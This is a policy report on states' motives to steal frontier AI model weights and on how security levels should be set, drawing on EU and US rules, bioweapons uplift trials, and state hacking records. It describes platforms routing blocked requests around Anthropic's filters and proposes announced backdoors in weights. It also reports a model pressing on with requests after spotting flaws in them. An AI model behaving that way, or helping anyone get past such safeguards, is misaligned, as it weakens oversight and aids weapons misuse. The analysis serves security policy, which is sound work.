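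General strategic value is a weaker reason to steal a model if states can get the same benefits more easily in other ways. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation already forms the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy. If distillation supplies most of a model's commercial value, S is correspondingly smaller, and the reason for stealing the weights would have to be either to get what distillation misses or to use the model in ways that a state wants to keep secret from the developer.

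The claim about mature programs also applies to only one kind of weapon at a time. A state with a mature nuclear program but little ability in biology might get a large uplift from a model strong in biology. Even a state with every existing weapon could want new ones, and Aschenbrenner himself expected superintelligence to produce new means of mass destruction. Such a state would be stealing a model that can do AI research partly for the weapons that later models might design. The stolen model would give no weapons uplift of its own, so the state would still pass the motive test, even though weapons were among its reasons.

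## The case that a state's motive should not decide the level of security

A developer that ties security to either weapons uplift or general strategic value has to predict what a capable state would want from a model. It can avoid that prediction in two ways. It can guard the weights against terrorists and insiders without trying to stop the most capable states, or it can protect a model according to how advanced it is in general, regardless of what it could do for a weapons program.

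### Guarding against terrorists and insiders

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no developer can plausibly secure its models against a superpower. They recommend security that can stop well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insiders, such as employees who would release the weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology.

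Hendrycks and colleagues object to going further mostly because of the drawbacks. Closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus, and a country that tried would become less competitive in AI and lose researchers. At most American AI companies, they write, at least one researcher in ten is a Chinese citizen, and many of the rest would have trouble passing the vetting for secret work. Dismissing these people would send their skills abroad, and the companies would have to move everyone else to an isolated site. They expect that even these measures would fail.

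In this argument, a superpower's own gain in weapons plays no part in setting the level of security, but weapons uplift still matters because published weights would be available to terrorists as well as governments. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists far more likely to create biological weapons than a superpower that steals a model. They therefore think the public release of a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a superpower. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

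This treats theft and public release as separate events, although one can lead to the other. After a theft, the safety of the copy depends on the thief's security. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from terrorists. They point to the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped contain the threat from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet collapse. But a state that had secretly stolen weights could hardly ask the victim's government to help guard them.

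The recommendation also leaves out states that are more capable than terrorist groups but less capable than superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues include "small pariah states" among the rogue actors who should not get dangerous AI, but they mention only terrorists and insiders in their security target. A small state with an intelligence service might get past defenses that would stop a terrorist group.

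### Theft in a system of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues have another reason not to shut superpowers out. They believe rival states already deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, because each can sabotage the others' AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

One proposed ladder of hostile acts begins with espionage. The next rung includes stealing weights and secretly degrading a rival's training runs. Higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centers, physical attacks on them, and wider hostilities. A state might therefore steal a model partly to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. That motive falls under general strategic value, but it depends less on what the thief could do with the model than on what the rival could do as its sole owner.

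On this theory, security that kept states out could be dangerous even if it cost nothing. A state that could no longer observe or disrupt a rival's project might attack the data center out of fear. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such security to the missile defenses that the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, point out that the level of security would have to be exact, strong enough to keep models from non-state actors but weak enough to let countries see and sabotage each other's projects. They leave open whether security at the leading projects will meet both conditions. RAND found that some attack methods are feasible only for states, which suggests that such a level exists, but a developer would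 struggle to stay at it as attackers improved.

The deterrence argument for leaving weights within a superpower's reach is also weaker than it seems. To deter a project by threatening sabotage, rivals must be able to observe and disable it, but they don't need to be able to copy its weights. A developer could guard the weights closely while its government allowed inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues already favor. Their stronger reason is therefore the cost of protecting the weights.

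### Whether partial protection buys time

The feasibility objection is strongest against SL5, RAND's highest security level. SL4 aims only to stop most routine state operations, and RAND considered it costly but achievable. Closing most routes for espionage may still be worthwhile even if a developer cannot close them all.

Partial protection can delay theft. If a state tries to steal a model once a year, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the average wait until the first success is 1/p years.

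| Chance of success per attempt | Average wait | Chance of theft within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 years | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 19 percent |

The figures are invented, and a determined state could respond to better security with more attempts or a larger operation. But delaying a theft by even a year or two gives defenders time to repair software or prepare for new biological threats, and it makes the stolen model less valuable in a race.

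Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly about rogue actors. They want several imperfect layers of defense, and they value nonproliferation partly because it gives governments time to make society more resilient. If imperfect protection is worth having against terrorists, it could be worth having against states. Any reason to treat states differently would have to come from the downsides of protecting against them, especially the loss of foreign researchers.

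That burden depends on who bears it and what the measures are. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which steps would most improve AI security. In the ranking by importance, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Using secure hardware to protect weights and other components while a model is running came fourth, and building tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights came eighth. Neither hardware measure requires a company to dismiss its foreign staff, though the report also calls for personnel vetting.

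Gekker and colleagues agree that no single company can handle threats from states. They conclude that governments should share classified intelligence with AI companies and invest in protection that the companies cannot justify commercially. This responds directly to the feasibility objection, but the ranking reflects expert opinion about priorities and does not show that the measures would stop a superpower. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the report for bias.

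Developers and governments can also discourage theft without making it harder. The threat of retaliation raises C, the cost of an attempt in the motive test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have. A state that could not trust a stolen copy would value it less, so W and S would both fall.

A developer that tries to stop only terrorists and insiders has a simple security goal. It does not need to know what foreign governments want, and it can keep the same goal as its models improve. But every model then gets the same limited protection against states, including models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind considers the theft of such a model much more dangerous than the theft of one that could only help hackers.

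### The EU Code's security goal

The alternative is to start from how advanced a model is compared with others. The European Union's AI Act does this for models with "systemic risk". It defines that risk partly by whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A model can cross that threshold without anyone testing whether it could help make a weapon.

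Developers can meet their obligations under the Act by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must set a "Security Goal" naming the threat actors its protection should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the developer must consider the model's current and expected capabilities.

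The Code's final wording names neither states nor a RAND security level. It mentions RAND's report on securing weights only as an example of guidance that developers can refer to when explaining how their measures meet the goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks for at least SL3 in one version of its example safety framework, but the Code does not require that level.

States could still count as "other expected threat actors", but to decide whether to expect them, a developer has to judge which states might want the model and could steal it. The Code therefore leaves the question of motive to the developer, and two companies with similar models could answer it differently.

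The Code is more specific about basic protection. Its measures include a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encryption of stored copies, background checks on staff with access, and outside security reviews where appropriate. A developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and can introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

Weapons uplift also remains relevant because developers must keep the risk from theft acceptable, and the risks they must assess include CBRN attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Although a model falls under the Code because of its general standing, the security it needs depends partly on the harm it could do.

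The European Commission exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if a state's motive decides the level of security, because a state gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But a model can be worse than another in general and still be better at biology. The exemption does not specify how to compare two such models, so anyone comparing them overall could miss the most dangerous capability.

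### The US control on exporting weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. The restrictions on weights applied to closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could adjust that limit.

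The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited both weapons uplift and general strategic value as reasons for its controls. It drew partly on assessments by American intelligence agencies that AI could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had separately found that AI might lower barriers to weapons of mass destruction for both states and non-state actors. Because the Bureau based its limit on computing power, it did not have to decide which of these uses mattered most.

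The rule required a license to send controlled weights abroad. It also covered weights produced outside the United States with computing equipment under American export controls, as well as modified versions of controlled models. One exception let companies headquartered in certain countries hold the weights in most foreign locations without a license if the storage facilities met specified security guidelines.

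Export licensing mainly governs lawful transfers, and a license requirement does not stop a thief. The rule's most direct protection against theft was the storage requirement, which covered only copies held abroad under the exception. A developer that kept its weights in the United States could comply without improving its security. The rule is evidence that the government considered advanced weights sensitive whatever their use, but it did not establish that their developers needed state-level security.

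In May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a second tier. These objections concern the harm from the whole framework, including the chip controls, and not whether stolen or exported weights could be dangerous.

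The rule nevertheless remained law a year later. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

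### What a compute limit measures

A limit on training compute, the total computing power used to train a model, is much easier to apply than a weapons threshold. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins and prepare its security in advance. Applying the limit does not require the biology tests that Anthropic found too ambiguous to persuade others. If states mostly want general strategic value, compute is also a rough measure of what attracts them, since models trained with more of it tend to be more useful for many purposes.

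Compute is a poor measure of any particular danger, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated the weapons risk with a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a specialized model may need far less compute than a general one, so it could fall below the limit even if it helped considerably with weapons development.

A fixed limit also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, performance that once required 10^25 operations would require about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, and a model that achieved it would fall below the EU limit. Developers would also train many more models that exceeded the limit but were no longer among the most advanced.

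The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's security chapter raised the second problem. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the obligations for systemic risk, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update the limit, let developers contest it more easily and consider thresholds based partly on capabilities. Such thresholds would make the rule more precise, but regulators would again have to decide which capabilities matter.

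## Which weapons programs would gain, and whether those states could steal a model

Help with weapons can be a state's deciding reason to steal a model only if its weapons program lacks something the model can supply and its intelligence service can obtain the weights. Google DeepMind expects that the actors who would gain most from a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Whether this is true of governments depends on what limits their weapons programs and how skilled their hackers are.

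### What holds weapons programs back

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argued that having the right instructions isn't enough for a state to make a weapon. She compared several biological weapons programs, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, and found that much of the knowledge they needed was tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. It also belonged to teams more than to individuals, so a program could lose it when members left or when managers kept groups apart.

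The Soviet biological weapons program had tens of thousands of employees and decades of state funding. Yet when it moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the written procedures were not enough, and experienced staff needed several years to make the process work. Iraq had far fewer specialists. It had filled munitions with biological agents by 1991, but their quality was poor. Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on secretive, top-down management that kept scientists from learning from one another.

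If she is right, a model would help a weak program less than one would expect from its test scores. It can explain a published method and suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't give the staff years of practice or make a frightened manager report bad news. Still, it has some of the value of an experienced colleague, because a whole team can consult it at any hour and the program can't lose it to resignation or retirement.

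Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they warn that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult laboratory work, but the Norwegian made an explosive rather than a biological weapon, and he needed only one device. States usually want reliable weapons in quantity, which the Soviet and Iraqi programs had trouble producing.

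If Brent and McKelvey are right that written instructions are enough, the implications for AI are also unclear. A model that gathers and explains such instructions would be more useful, but so would a library, and the model's uplift is only what it adds to what the library already provides.

Nuclear programs face a different obstacle, because the material for a bomb is much harder to get than the design. Making the material takes large plants, specialized equipment and years of operation. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, enrichment plants were among the main targets. Israel also killed nuclear scientists, presumably because it thought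 their expertise mattered too. A model might replace some of that expertise, but Iran would still have to rebuild its plants.

Suppose a weapons program spends a share f of its time on work that a model can speed up, such as reading the literature, design and data analysis. If the model makes this work k times as fast, the program needs (1 − f) + f/k of its original time.

| Share of the program's time that a model can speed up | Time needed if that work goes ten times as fast | Time needed if that work takes no time at all |
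|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 91 percent | 90 percent |
| 30 percent | 73 percent | 70 percent |
| 60 percent | 46 percent | 40 percent |

The shares are invented. A nuclear program that spends most of its time building and running plants would be close to the first row, and even a far better model would hardly help it further. A biological program trying to design something new could be closer to the last row.

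The formula compares two programs that both succeed, so it omits the main gain for a moderately resourced program, which is success that it might never have achieved without help. It also omits new kinds of weapon, which may be the main gain for a mature program. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons and still paid thousands of scientists to work on new ones, because a weapon that the other side has not prepared for is more useful than a familiar one. If a model made such weapons possible, the most advanced programs could be the best placed to use the model.

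A mature program might also want a model to help it stay secret, because a program that needed fewer scientists would have fewer potential defectors. Ken Alibek, who had been a senior official in the Soviet program, described it after moving to the United States in 1992.

So W, the value of the uplift in the motive test, is probably above zero for a mature program. But a state with nuclear weapons already has a powerful deterrent, so a new biological weapon would add less to its security than to that of a state without nuclear weapons.

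### Substitution and acceleration

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that block advanced work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners and has the relevant filters lifted. Both have the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have the unfiltered model.

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

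Both findings can be true because CB-2 now requires that a model substitute for scarce specialists, not just make existing ones faster. A moderately resourced program lacks these specialists, so it would benefit most from substitution. A mature program already employs them and would benefit mainly from acceleration. A model could therefore help a mature program a good deal without reaching the level at which Anthropic recommends SL4. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

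Anthropic's strongest evidence that AI can substitute for specialist expertise came from a defensive planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

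This result is suggestive, but six teams is a small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2). The time saved is also the graders' estimate, since no team worked without the model. The teams wrote plans, and planning is the part of a project that a language model speeds up most.

Other trials came closer to weapons work. Five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the uplift was weakest in acquiring and producing material, where a program depends most on practical skill. Every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift, but the trial was too small to measure the effect precisely.

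Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions that include images, while experts averaged 0.221. This is some evidence that models can acquire laboratory know-how, although answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out.

Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 mainly because it rarely proposed anything new and showed poor judgment. It produced overoptimistic plans and went ahead with requests even after detecting flaws in them. These failings matter less to a mature program, whose experts can catch the mistakes, than to a weak program that uses the model because it lacks such experts. Anthropic also found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial expertise in both the science and the use of the models. So the programs that most need a model may not gain the most from it.

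The company thinks a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It still rates the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, partly because it does not believe such states are currently prioritizing an attempt.

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic based its case for low risk in this area on the limited capabilities of the model it was assessing. By June, part of the case depended on what states want. If they begin to prioritize such a theft, the risk could rise even if the model stays the same.

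Anthropic has also since found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, does not reach CB-2, and in September it concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short but considers the evidence thin. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and it criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check.

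### What novice trials leave out

The best controlled evidence about AI and laboratory work comes from people with almost no training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5 percent of the group with models (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the group without them (roughly five people).

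The result is reassuring about amateurs, although the group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and the trial used models from mid-2025. It is weak evidence about states. A state program starts with people who can already do what most of the novices could not, so it needs help at later, harder stages that the trial did not include. It would also assign specialists to get the most out of a stolen model.

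The trial therefore can't settle whether weapons uplift would motivate a state to steal a model. A model could fail to turn novices into virologists and still save a government laboratory months of work. And a model that raised novices to the level of a trained technician would add nothing for a state that already has plenty of technicians.

### State laboratories that already use American models

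Some state-supported laboratories already want help from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full account of the misuse investigation reported earlier in the press, describes five cases in biology. Neither the press coverage nor the full account names the countries, but several of the projects had state funding or took place at state-linked institutions.

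In one case, an online platform gave access to American models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work at a military research institute on altering how well a virus spreads. The platform's developers then routed sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies.

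In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, calls the people involved in these cases "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and notes that the same research can serve medicine. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

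It may be impossible to establish a state's intent from a scientist's requests to a model. Most researchers in the Soviet program believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even a scientist who described the work honestly might not know what the state wanted.

For the motive test, how these laboratories got help matters as much as what the help was for. They used resellers, false accounts and servers in the United States, all of which cost far less than an operation to steal weights. They could also use other models. W includes only what stolen weights would add to this existing access, which may be little for much scientific work. Anthropic treats even Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model in its mid-priced line, as having CB-1 capabilities, the level at which a model can help people make known weapons.

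Better safeguards could widen the gap, though. One researcher planning work on bird flu could use only old, weak Claude models because the filters on stronger ones blocked the subject. As developers put their best biological capabilities behind filters and vetting, a weapons program has more to gain from stolen weights, which have neither. The program could also run stolen weights privately, whereas Anthropic detected these users, closed their accounts and informed governments.

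The same investigation found people using Claude for conventional weapons, which this report counts under general strategic value. In one case, Claude substituted for human software engineers when a group in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In another case, Claude presumably only accelerated the work. A user in China, whom Anthropic links to a defense manufacturer, had Claude draft and repeatedly criticize a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, which an established manufacturer could probably have written without it.

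### Need and ability in China, Russia and Iran

The U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), gives the American government's view of other countries' weapons programs. The department has assessed for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, and it has raised concerns about research in China and Iran. All four governments deny breaking the treaty that bans such weapons. The public assessments come from a rival government and give little detail about how advanced any program is or what it lacks.

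China already has a growing nuclear arsenal, so it does not need a model to obtain one. Its need for a model in biology is harder to judge. The Washington Times (2025) reported the State Department's finding that in 2024 China's military continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses and used AI in the work. Concern about chemical weapons has eased. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* notes that China declared a small former program in 1997 and that international inspectors have verified its dismantling.

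There is little doubt that China could steal a model. American and allied agencies have attributed to it a long campaign against telecommunications companies, known as Salt Typhoon, and another campaign, Volt Typhoon, which gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States. China also has a large AI industry and a military that could use a model in many ways. The general strategic value of a model is probably higher for China than for any other likely thief, and China would very likely try to steal a valuable enough model even if the model had no biological knowledge. China's interest in AI for toxin research shows that a model would also have some value to its weapons programs, but that value would seldom determine whether China tried to steal one.

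Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and much of the Soviet biological program, so it has less to learn than most states about producing known weapons, though it might want new ones. Its intelligence services are among the most capable. In 2021 the United States and Britain blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds operation, which breached government agencies and technology companies through a tampered software update.

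Anthropic describes a more recent espionage campaign, consistent with the Russian hackers that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, that mostly targeted Ukrainian and other European governments and companies that make drones or their parts. The attackers stole all the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned. A Russian service with these priorities would have many uses for a stolen model in espionage and on the battlefield. Russia has fewer advanced chips than China and would gain less in AI research, but S could still clear the hurdle comfortably.

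Iran fits Google DeepMind's expectation better. It has no nuclear weapons, and the attacks of 2025 left it with damaged plants and fewer scientists. A model could help make up for the lost scientists but wouldn't help much with the damaged plants. The State Department is also concerned about Iran's biological research. Iran's hackers are persistent but have usually gone after easier targets than a well-guarded AI developer. American agencies blamed them for the 2024 hack of Donald Trump's presidential campaign and for a series of intrusions in 2023 into industrial equipment, including at water utilities, where many devices still had default passwords.

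Iran may therefore resemble State B in the motive test, with a low chance of success and a relatively high W. But if a developer's security makes that chance very low, Iran will not try to steal the model, regardless of the weapons uplift.

| State | Weapons programs | Demonstrated ability to steal | Likely effect of weapons uplift on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Nuclear arsenal; American concerns about biological and toxin research | Very high | Small, since other uses would usually be enough |
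| Russia | Nuclear arsenal; biological program, according to the United States | Very high | Small, unless it especially wants new biological weapons |
| Iran | No nuclear weapons; American concerns about biological research | Moderate | Possibly decisive, but only if security is weak |
| North Korea | Nuclear arsenal; biological program, according to the United States | High | Depends on what else its hackers could steal |

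The judgments in the last two columns are rough. Even a state with moderate skills could steal a model if it had an unusually successful year or recruited one well-placed employee.

### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for the claim that actors who need help with weapons can't steal a model. It is poor and largely cut off from foreign science, and it gives its weapons programs priority over almost everything else. Its hackers are also among the most successful at theft in the world.

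In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record at the time. A United Nations panel that monitored sanctions had reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and that the money reportedly helped to fund weapons of mass destruction. The victims had a strong incentive to guard their assets, since a cryptocurrency company that loses its customers' money may not survive.

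These thefts show patience and skill in deceiving employees, which would also be useful against an AI company. They also show that a low national income doesn't keep a government from mounting an OC3 operation, which by RAND's estimate costs less than a thousandth of what North Korea took from Bybit. But they don't show that North Korea could steal a model. A thief can move a fortune in cryptocurrency with a few short messages, whereas the weights of a frontier model fill very large files, and a developer can limit how much data leaves its systems.

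North Korea also places workers inside foreign companies. Thousands of its programmers take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send most of their pay to the state. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice described a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Someone abroad used the scheme to access files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data under US export controls.

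Companies that check their staff can still hire such workers. KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies in security, took one on in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Its security team noticed suspicious activity when his new computer arrived and cut off his access the same evening, stopping the intrusion. At a developer that lets only a few people access the weights, a remote programmer would also still have to gain that access. But Google DeepMind's SL2+ relies partly on background checks, which this method was designed to defeat.

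Most of these workers seem to be after wages, and most of the hackers after money. But North Korea also steals for its weapons programs. In July 2024, American, British and South Korean agencies accused a group within its military intelligence service of breaking into defense, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organizations to obtain technical information for its military and nuclear programs. The group funded its operations partly by extorting ransoms from American hospitals. If the agencies are right, at least one state that wants weapons knowledge is willing and able to steal it from computers abroad. The agencies did not describe any of these operations as targeting a model's weights.

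What a model could add to North Korea's weapons is less certain. The country has tested six nuclear devices and makes its own nuclear material, so general advice would no longer help its nuclear program much. Its biological program is more likely to gain, because the country's scientists have little contact with colleagues abroad and a model could partly make up for that. But nobody outside the country has published a reliable account of what that program can do.

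A model's general strategic value to North Korea is easier to see. A model good at finding software flaws and imitating job applicants would help the hackers and programmers who bring in much of the country's foreign currency. Some of that money would go to weapons, but it still counts toward S in the motive test. But North Korea has few advanced chips, so it could run some copies of a stolen model but would gain little in AI research.

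It may also be able to use models without stealing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological filters on the platforms where outside contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have stopped even the least sophisticated actors the filters were meant to block. The report does not link any of the contractors to a state, and the models would still have refused some requests. But a country that specializes in remote work under false names is well placed to exploit such a gap, and a weapons program with this kind of access would gain less from stealing the weights.

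North Korea has little to lose from retaliation, since it is already under heavy sanctions and has a nuclear deterrent. Its main cost may be lost income, because specialists who spend a year targeting an AI company can't spend that year robbing cryptocurrency exchanges. C in the motive test should therefore include the money they would otherwise have brought in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of success p is 0.1, the weapons uplift W is worth 30 and everything else S is worth 60.

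| Cost C, including lost income from other thefts | Hurdle C/p | Attempts the theft for S alone (60)? | Attempts it for W + S (90)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 70 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | No | No |

In the middle row, North Korea steals the model only because of the weapons uplift, even though it values the other uses twice as highly. A modest rise or fall in the cost of the theft would move it to a different row, and an AI developer controls only part of that cost. If cryptocurrency exchanges became much harder to rob, North Korea's hackers would give up less by turning to AI companies, and they might steal a model even if it couldn't help with weapons.

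## What states and their companies have taken so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. By early November 2026, no government or developer had announced a weight theft by a state. The nearest recent evidence is the theft of trade secrets from Google and the distillation of American models by Chinese companies. Two Cold War cases are also useful, because archives have since revealed much of what the spies took.

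### Weights that have already leaked

Weights have also leaked from developers in other ways. Meta's LLaMA model spread online in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access and made the files available to everyone at once, so they are not evidence of what a state would want.

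In a more recent case, outside intruders breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, twice in October 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company at first detected no unauthorized access to its customers' models or datasets. On November 10, five weeks after discovering the first breach, it disclosed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

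UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that nobody had identified the people behind the later attack. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the company suspects a financial motive, perhaps a plan to resell access to language models. Fireworks mainly offers developers open models, which anyone can download. Nothing in these accounts points to a state or to the loss of a complete frontier model. But if a company can take weeks to establish that criminals reached its customers' weights, a careful intelligence service might go unnoticed for much longer, so some thefts by states may be missing from the public record.

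### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

The files described Google's specialized AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. They didn't contain a finished model. A company with these files would still have needed to build the hardware and train its own models, but it could have avoided some of the expensive engineering Google had already done.

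While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, he wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors presented evidence that he intended to help two entities under Chinese government control develop a supercomputer and AI chips.

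The theft is therefore linked to the Chinese state, but mostly through Ding's own intentions. American law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The government doesn't have to request the theft or even know about it. The verdict establishes what Ding intended, but it doesn't show that a Chinese agency sent him.

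The program he applied to still shows China's interest. A state that rewards people for bringing home advanced computing technology does not need to choose each target itself. The potential benefit in this case was faster AI development, a form of general strategic value, and the charges did not involve weapons uplift.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest body of evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese developers, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had run an even larger campaign between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying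 of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

Much of the copying concerned agentic abilities, which let a model carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, often by using other software.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for use in training; avoiding censored topics |
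| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agentic coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

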